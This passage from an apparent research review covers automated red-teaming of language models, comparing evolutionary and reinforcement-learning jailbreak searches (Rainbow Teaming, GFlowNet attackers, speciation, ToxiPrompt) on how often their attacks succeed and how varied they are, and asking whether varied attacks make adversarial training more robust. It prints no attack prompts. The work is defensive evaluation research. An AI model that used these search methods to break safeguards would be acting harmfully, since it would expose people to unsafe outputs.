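Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can only "*fail to prove that the defense is broken!*" They also warn against treating their own attacks as a target, since tuning a defence to beat a known search doesn't show that it can withstand other attacks. They recommend that developers try to break their own defence by hand, because developers know best where it might be weak, and then release it in a form that other people can easily attack.

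A failed search can still support a narrower claim, for example that two named attackers, with 200 queries per run and five restarts, succeeded on none of 100 goals. If the goals are a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the success rate for those attackers and that budget is about 3%. Other researchers can then test the claim with a stronger attack.

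## Diversity of attacks against success rate

An attack success rate measures how often attacks work, but not how many different weaknesses they exploit. A search can raise its success rate by producing many similar prompts. Rainbow Teaming normally discards a new prompt if its wording is too close to its parent's. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed this filter, the share of working prompts in the final archive rose from 92% to 99%. The prompts also became far more alike, as shown by a rise in self-BLEU, a measure of their textual similarity, from 0.42 to 0.79.

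Training on varied attacks should protect a model better than training on near-copies, and the most direct comparison supports this. Models trained on attacks from a method designed for variety resisted 99.7% of attacks on average, compared with 81.5% for models trained on attacks from an ordinary reinforcement-learning attacker. But the two methods also differed in other ways, and few other experiments have tested the effect of variety directly.

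### Why a search repeats itself

Small advantages compound over generations of selection. Suppose a population is half role-play prompts and half appeals to authority. In each generation, 60% of the role-play prompts and 40% of the appeals to authority survive, and every survivor leaves the same number of offspring of its own kind. After ten generations, role-play prompts outnumber appeals to authority by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so appeals to authority have almost disappeared from the population even though they still work fairly often.

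Attackers trained by reinforcement learning have a similar problem. They usually maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the attacker model and $r(x)$ is the judge's score for the target's reply to prompt $x$. The second term is a penalty that grows as the attacker's prompts become less like those of an ordinary language model, $p_{\text{ref}}$. Without the penalty, an attacker could do no better than to write its highest-scoring prompt every time. With it, the best possible attacker is

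$$p^{*}(x)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

In theory, the objective already allows for variety, because this attacker would write two prompts equally often if they scored the same and were equally natural. In practice, an attacker learns from the prompts it has tried, so once one kind starts earning rewards, it writes more of that kind and rarely tries anything else. Yun and colleagues found that such attackers tend to settle on the attacks that are easiest to find.

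Without the filter, the search reused a few effective prompts in many cells of Rainbow Teaming's archive, with only small changes. Each cell has its own risk category and attack style, which should prevent this, but the categories overlap. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Measure | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 92% | 99% |
| Self-BLEU (shared words) | 0.42 | 0.79 |
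| ROUGE-L (shared word sequences) | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| BERTScore (similar meaning) | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Compression ratio | 3.10 | 6.35 |

The compression ratio measures how much a file of the prompts shrinks when a standard program compresses it, and repetitive text shrinks more. The unfiltered prompts were more alike on all four measures. The filter discarded about 24% of the mutated prompts, which is a small loss given the extra variety.

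### Four measures of diversity

Self-BLEU compares each prompt with all the others in a set $P$ of $M$ prompts:

$$\text{Self-BLEU}(P)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\text{BLEU}\big(p_k,\;P\setminus\{p_k\}\big)$$

Self-BLEU measures how many of a prompt's words and short phrases also appear in the other prompts in its set. A low score doesn't guarantee that the attacks differ, because a language model can reword one trick in many ways, and random strings of words would score best. The score also tends to rise with the size of the set, since each prompt has more texts to overlap with. Published scores may not be comparable, because *RainbowPlus* counts single words, while *ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) counts phrases of up to four words.

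Embedding distance compares meaning instead of wording. Researchers compute one embedding for each prompt and average the distance between all pairs. But an average can hide how the prompts are grouped. Suppose one set has two equally large clusters 0.4 apart, and another has twenty equally large clusters, each 0.2 from the others. If the prompts within each cluster are nearly identical, the average distances are about 0.20 and 0.19, so the set with two kinds of attack looks slightly more diverse than the set with twenty. Embeddings also depend strongly on topic, so the same role-play trick applied to fraud and to weapons may look like two distant attacks.

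Researchers can measure diversity by sorting prompts into groups and counting the groups, but the count depends on how they measure similarity. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, sorted 3,139 prompts twice with the same clustering method and threshold. Embedding distance produced 167 groups, the largest of which held 14% of the grouped prompts. A measure of whether two prompts imply each other produced 86 groups, one of which held 88%.

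Archive coverage is the share of cells that contain a prompt or, in a stricter version, a successful prompt. It can mislead as a measure of diversity. The unfiltered Rainbow Teaming archive had a working prompt in nearly every cell, but its prompts were much less varied than those in the filtered archive. Rainbow Teaming also assigns each prompt to a cell before the mutator writes it, so the cell's label describes what the mutator was told to write, which may not match the prompt. Even full coverage can't reveal an attack style missing from the original list.

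Counting distinct strategies comes closest to what a developer wants to know. A plain count gives a strategy with one success the same weight as a strategy with fifty, so it helps to calculate an effective number:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k\log q_k\Big)$$

Here $q_k$ is the share of successes that use strategy $k$. Twenty equally common strategies give an effective number of 20. If 90 successes use one strategy and 10 use another, the effective number is only 1.4. The measure's drawback is that someone has to decide what counts as a strategy. A practical way to check whether two groups of prompts use different strategies is to train the model to refuse one group and see whether the other still works. If both stop working, they were probably exploiting the same weakness.

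### Ninety-five successes or sixty

In a hypothetical example, two searches attack the same target and each produces 100 prompts. One archive is narrow, with 95 successful prompts split about evenly between two strategies. The other is varied, with 60 successful prompts, three from each of twenty strategies. The narrow archive is better evidence that the target is easy to break, but a defender can learn more from the varied one about what needs fixing.

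Suppose 25 strategies work against the target, each on 40% of attempts. Training on about 47 examples of a strategy cuts its success rate to 1%, and training on three examples cuts it to 10%. Strategies missing from the training data still work 40% of the time.

| Test after training | Trained on the narrow archive | Trained on the varied archive |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts using the strategies from training | 1% | 10% |
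| One attempt with a randomly chosen strategy | 37% | 16% |
| At least one success from trying all 25 strategies once | over 99.9% | 99% |

The test in the top row resembles the usual check on held-out prompts from the same search, and it makes the weaker model look stronger. Training on the narrow archive looks ten times as good because the test covers only two strategies, and the model was trained thoroughly on both. Against an attacker who might use any strategy, the success rate after training on the varied archive is less than half the rate after training on the narrow one. A patient attacker would still break either model, because even the varied training leaves out five strategies.

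The advantage of variety also depends on how much a model learns from three examples of a strategy. If three examples cut that strategy's success rate only from 40% to 35%, a randomly chosen strategy would succeed 36% of the time after varied training, nearly the same rate as after narrow training. A developer therefore needs many kinds of attack and enough examples of each.

### Archives with many prompts per cell

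*RainbowPlus* addresses the shortage of examples by keeping every prompt that scores well enough, instead of only the best one in each cell:

$$G[z]\leftarrow G[z]\cup\{x' : f(x')>0.6\}$$

The set $G[z]$ contains the prompts in cell $z$, and $f(x')$ is a small safety classifier's estimate of the probability that the target's reply is unsafe. Against Ministral 8B, a search of 1,000 iterations collected about 10,400 different prompts, compared with 100 for the original method.

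*RainbowPlus* also includes a version that reports only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell, to allow a fair comparison of success rates. This version raised the attack success rate against Ministral from 54.4% to 95.6% on one set of starting prompts, and against Gemma 2 9B from 2.8% to 89.0% on another. Its diversity, measured as 1 minus self-BLEU, was about 0.84, similar to the original's, so success seems to have risen without a loss of variety.

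The diversity score, however, covers only the version with one prompt per cell, because calculating self-BLEU for the full collection would take too long. It is therefore unknown whether the 10,400 prompts include thousands of distinct attacks or thousands of rewordings. The classifier that guided the search and the one that judged the results are also two sizes of the same model, Llama Guard 3. When Llama Guard's scores guided Rainbow Teaming, the search exploited the classifier's quirks, so part of the gain here may also be an artefact of the judge.

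The original method's 2.8% success rate is also surprisingly low, given that it succeeded more than 90% of the time against every model Samvelyan and colleagues tried. The *RainbowPlus* experiments ran half as many iterations and used a mutator with 3 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, which may have lowered the original method's success rate.

### Dividing the population into species

Speciation groups prompts by similarity during the search, whereas archives need a list of categories in advance. Each group, or species, supplies its own parents, so a successful kind of prompt can't easily crowd out the rest.

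Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, tried this on Llama 3.1 8B. They measured similarity with a 70% weight on the prompts' meaning and 30% on how a toxicity classifier scored the replies. Each species could hold up to 25 prompts, and the search stopped breeding from a species after seven generations without progress.

Over five runs, searches with species reached a highest toxicity score of about 0.73, compared with 0.47 without, and their prompts covered more topics. Most of the gain was at the top of the range, as the 95th percentile was almost the same (0.30 with species and 0.31 without). The experiment was small, but it suggests that protecting variety can help a search find stronger attacks.

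Their later paper, which introduced the two ways of grouping prompts described above, is less encouraging. It compares five versions of the search over ten runs, each with the same 50 starting prompts and a budget of 2,000 evaluations. The leader versions form each species around its best prompt, while the chain versions group two prompts together if a series of similar prompts connects them. The score is a moderation classifier's rating of how much illicit content the reply contains, averaged over the 50 best prompts.

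| Version | Median number of species | Median score of the top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No species | n/a | 0.60 |
| Embedding distance, leader | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embedding distance, chain | 55 | 0.80 |
| Mutual implication, leader | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Mutual implication, chain | 2 | 0.80 |

The version with two species did as well as the version with 55, so having more species doesn't guarantee better attacks. Results varied so much between runs that Shelar and Desell could not establish that the chain versions beat the leader versions. In all five versions, the 50 best prompts became more alike as the search went on, and speciation didn't consistently prevent this.

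However, the two versions that scored 0.80 had found very different sets of prompts. With embedding distance, 21 species had a best prompt scoring at least 0.9, and together they covered 20 topics. With mutual implication, 70 prompts outside any species scored that high, but they covered only seven topics, and 34 of them were associated with a single starting prompt. A developer would have no reason to prefer either set based on the score alone.

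### Attackers rewarded for variety

The obvious way to make trained attackers more varied is to reward new prompts as well as successful ones. Curiosity-driven red teaming, introduced in 2024, added a bonus for prompts unlike those the attacker had already written. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, found it hard to balance novelty and success. Some attackers still repeated themselves, while others wrote varied prompts that rarely worked. The same year, OpenAI published a method that first generates varied goals and then trains an attacker to pursue each one in ways unlike its earlier attempts.

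Lee and colleagues used a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a method that trains a model to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. If three prompts have rewards of 10, 9 and 8, an attacker that maximises reward always writes the one worth 10. A GFlowNet attacker would write them 37%, 33% and 30% of the time. Training minimises

$$L(x)=\big(\log Z+\log p_\theta(x)-\log R(x)\big)^2$$

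where $R(x)$ is the reward and $Z$ is a learned number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the loss is zero for every prompt, then $p_\theta(x)=R(x)/Z$, which is the proportional sampling the researchers want.

The reward combines how harmful the reply is with how natural the prompt sounds, and the result depends heavily on how the two are weighted. The attacker writes unnatural prompts that exploit the judge's mistakes if harm has too much weight, and harmless prompts if naturalness does. Lee and colleagues therefore added a step that took less than 5% of the training time. They collected all the prompts that scored well on both measures during training and trained a fresh copy of the attacker to imitate them, weighting each prompt equally.

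GFlowNet attackers can still get stuck. Yun and colleagues show one that kept rewording a request for help finding someone's home address. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, blame unstable training, made worse by noisy scores from the judge. Their remedy is to train on pairs of prompts. Subtracting the condition for one prompt from the condition for another gives

$$\log p_\theta(x_1)-\log p_\theta(x_2)=\log R(x_1)-\log R(x_2)$$

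and $Z$ cancels out, so the attacker no longer has to estimate it.

*ToxiPrompt* trains its attacker for variety and effectiveness in separate stages. The attacker first learns to write varied prompts, with no reward for harm, and then learns to make them more effective, with a smaller reward for novelty. Lee and Lee compared it with four other attackers against Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Distinct-2 is the share of two-word phrases in the prompts that are unique, so a higher score means the prompts are more varied. Toxicity is a classifier's score for the worst of several replies.

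| Attacker | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven | 0.466 | 0.341 | 0.158 |
| Gradient-based | 0.403 | 0.650 | 0.467 |
| GFlowNet | 0.433 | 0.405 | 0.568 |
| CALM (a later curiosity method) | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.610 |
| *ToxiPrompt* | 0.030 | 0.946 | 0.651 |

*ToxiPrompt* had the most varied prompts and drew the most toxic replies, while the method with the least varied prompts drew the least toxic, so comparing methods shows no sign of a tradeoff between diversity and success. Three people who rated a sample of each method's most harmful replies also ranked *ToxiPrompt* highest. But both diversity measures count words, and a self-BLEU of 0.03 is low enough to raise doubts about the prompts' coherence. *ToxiPrompt* also starts from a large collection of attacks written by people, which probably accounts for some of the variety.

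### Whether the tradeoff is inherent

Requiring a set of 100 attack prompts to be varied can lower the highest success rate the set could reach but can't raise it, because the requirement only rules out some of the possible sets. It may not lower the rate at all if the target has enough weaknesses for a search to find 100 different attacks that work. Rainbow Teaming came close to this with Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, where 98% of the prompts in its archives succeeded.

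However, no search finds the best possible set of attacks, and variety can help a search find a better set by providing stepping stones to stronger attacks. Rainbow Teaming's ablations suggest this, as do the early speciation results.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested how requiring variety affects an evolutionary search for failures in GPT-OSS 20B. The search looked for six kinds of failure, including data leaks and misuse of tools. The full version had to vary its prompts and find several kinds of failure within 1,000 prompts. It found 47 distinct failures, covering all six kinds. Without the requirement to vary prompts, the search found 39 failures of four kinds. Without the requirement to cover several kinds, it found 44 failures of only two kinds.

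In this experiment, variety increased the number of failures found. The result is weaker than it looks because the researchers counted distinct failures, and a search that repeats itself will find fewer of those. A difference of eight failures on one model could also be partly due to chance. Still, the loss of four kinds of failure, which the total of 44 does not show, is hard to dismiss.

The tradeoff seems to come mostly from what the search is rewarded for and how many queries it can make. Some kinds of attack take longer to find. A search with a fixed number of queries must either use them to look for those attacks or collect more examples of what already works, and it will do the second if it is rewarded only for success. Allowing more queries should therefore narrow the gap, although nobody seems to have measured how more iterations affect the gap between Rainbow Teaming's 92% and 99%.

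Adversarial training probably worsens the tradeoff between diversity and success rate. Once a model resists most strategies, a search that must use all of them will fail more often, while one that can focus on the remaining weakness may still do well. A drop in the success rate of a diverse archive of attacks can therefore exaggerate how much harder the model is to break.

### Removing strategies or weakening all of them

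Training could halve an attack success rate in two ways. Suppose 20 attack strategies each work half the time against a model. Training might lower every one to 25%, or it might eliminate ten and leave the others at 50%. An attacker who picks strategies at random succeeds on 25% of attempts in both cases. An evolutionary search does better in the second case, because it can drop the strategies that fail. Once it finds one that still works, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, compared with 76% if every strategy works 25% of the time.

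The effective number of strategies stays at 20 if training weakens them all equally and falls to 10 if half of them disappear. Researchers could calculate it by labelling the successful attacks before and after training, but they usually report only the overall success rate. For example, Rainbow Teaming reached 39% against the trained Llama 2, which could mean that four attack styles still worked for almost every topic or that every style worked some of the time.

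The evidence suggests that training often stops particular attack strategies from working. R2D2 resisted GCG but not TAP, and one of Freeman and colleagues' handwritten arguments worked as well after training as before. SecPO improved resistance more generally, but most of the injections that still worked used the same strategy.

Yun and colleagues' method, Active Attacks, relies on this effect. At regular intervals, they train the target to refuse the attacks found so far, then reset the attacker to its original weights and clear its stored attempts. The old attacks no longer earn rewards, so the attacker has to find different ones. In their examples, it went beyond privacy to prompts about violence and hatred. If the training had weakened all attacks equally, the easiest ones would have stayed the easiest, and nothing would have pushed the attacker toward others.

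### Whether varied training data gives wider robustness

The same paper has the most direct test of whether variety helps the defender. Yun and colleagues trained four small models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) to refuse prompts collected by different attackers, and tested each model against several attack methods. The table gives the average share of attacks that failed to draw a harmful reply, with the variation across three runs.

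| Source of the training prompts | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| No training | 39.6% ± 2.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (REINFORCE) | 81.5% ± 3.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty reward | 82.9% ± 2.9 |
| GFlowNet | 91.0% ± 2.8 |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 99.7% ± 0.1 |

The novelty reward made no clear difference. Proportional sampling helped, and retraining the target during the search helped further while adding only about 6% to the computation.

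Training on ordinary GFlowNet prompts left models vulnerable to the wider set of attacks produced by Active Attacks, which succeeded 31.28% of the time. Training with Active Attacks protected models against nearly all ordinary GFlowNet attacks, which succeeded only 0.07% of the time.

This is good evidence for variety, but it isn't a controlled test. The methods may also have produced different numbers of prompts, or prompts of different strength, and either could affect the training. The attacks shown in the paper are mostly direct questions on harmful subjects, and the untrained models failed on about 60% of attacks. A model could learn to refuse such questions and still fail against a good jailbreak. The classifier that rewarded the attackers also judged the results. A new attacker trained from scratch against each finished model would be a harder test than swapping attacks between methods.

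Lee and colleagues report that models trained on their GFlowNet prompts resisted other reinforcement-learning attackers better than models trained on those attackers' own prompts did, with no loss of performance on other tasks. Tamber and colleagues got the broadest protection by combining several kinds of attack, while Freeman and colleagues gained little from adding more attacks of the same kind.

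Variety may matter in the model's replies as well as in the prompts. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that methods which perturb hidden activations usually push the model towards a fixed set of harmful answers, so the model learns to avoid only a narrow range of behaviour. Its alternative searches for perturbations that change the model's behaviour in many ways, without a fixed target answer. The paper measures this variety with semantic entropy, which is high when a model's outputs have many different meanings, and reports better resistance to jailbreaks.

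A controlled test would vary only the diversity of the training attacks. A developer could run Rainbow Teaming's search with and without its similarity filter, take 1,000 successful prompts from each version, and train a separate copy of the same model on each set. New searches against both copies, including one with a different kind of attacker, would show whether the extra diversity was worth the lower success rate. Samvelyan and colleagues had both kinds of archive in 2024, but their published training experiment doesn't make this comparison.
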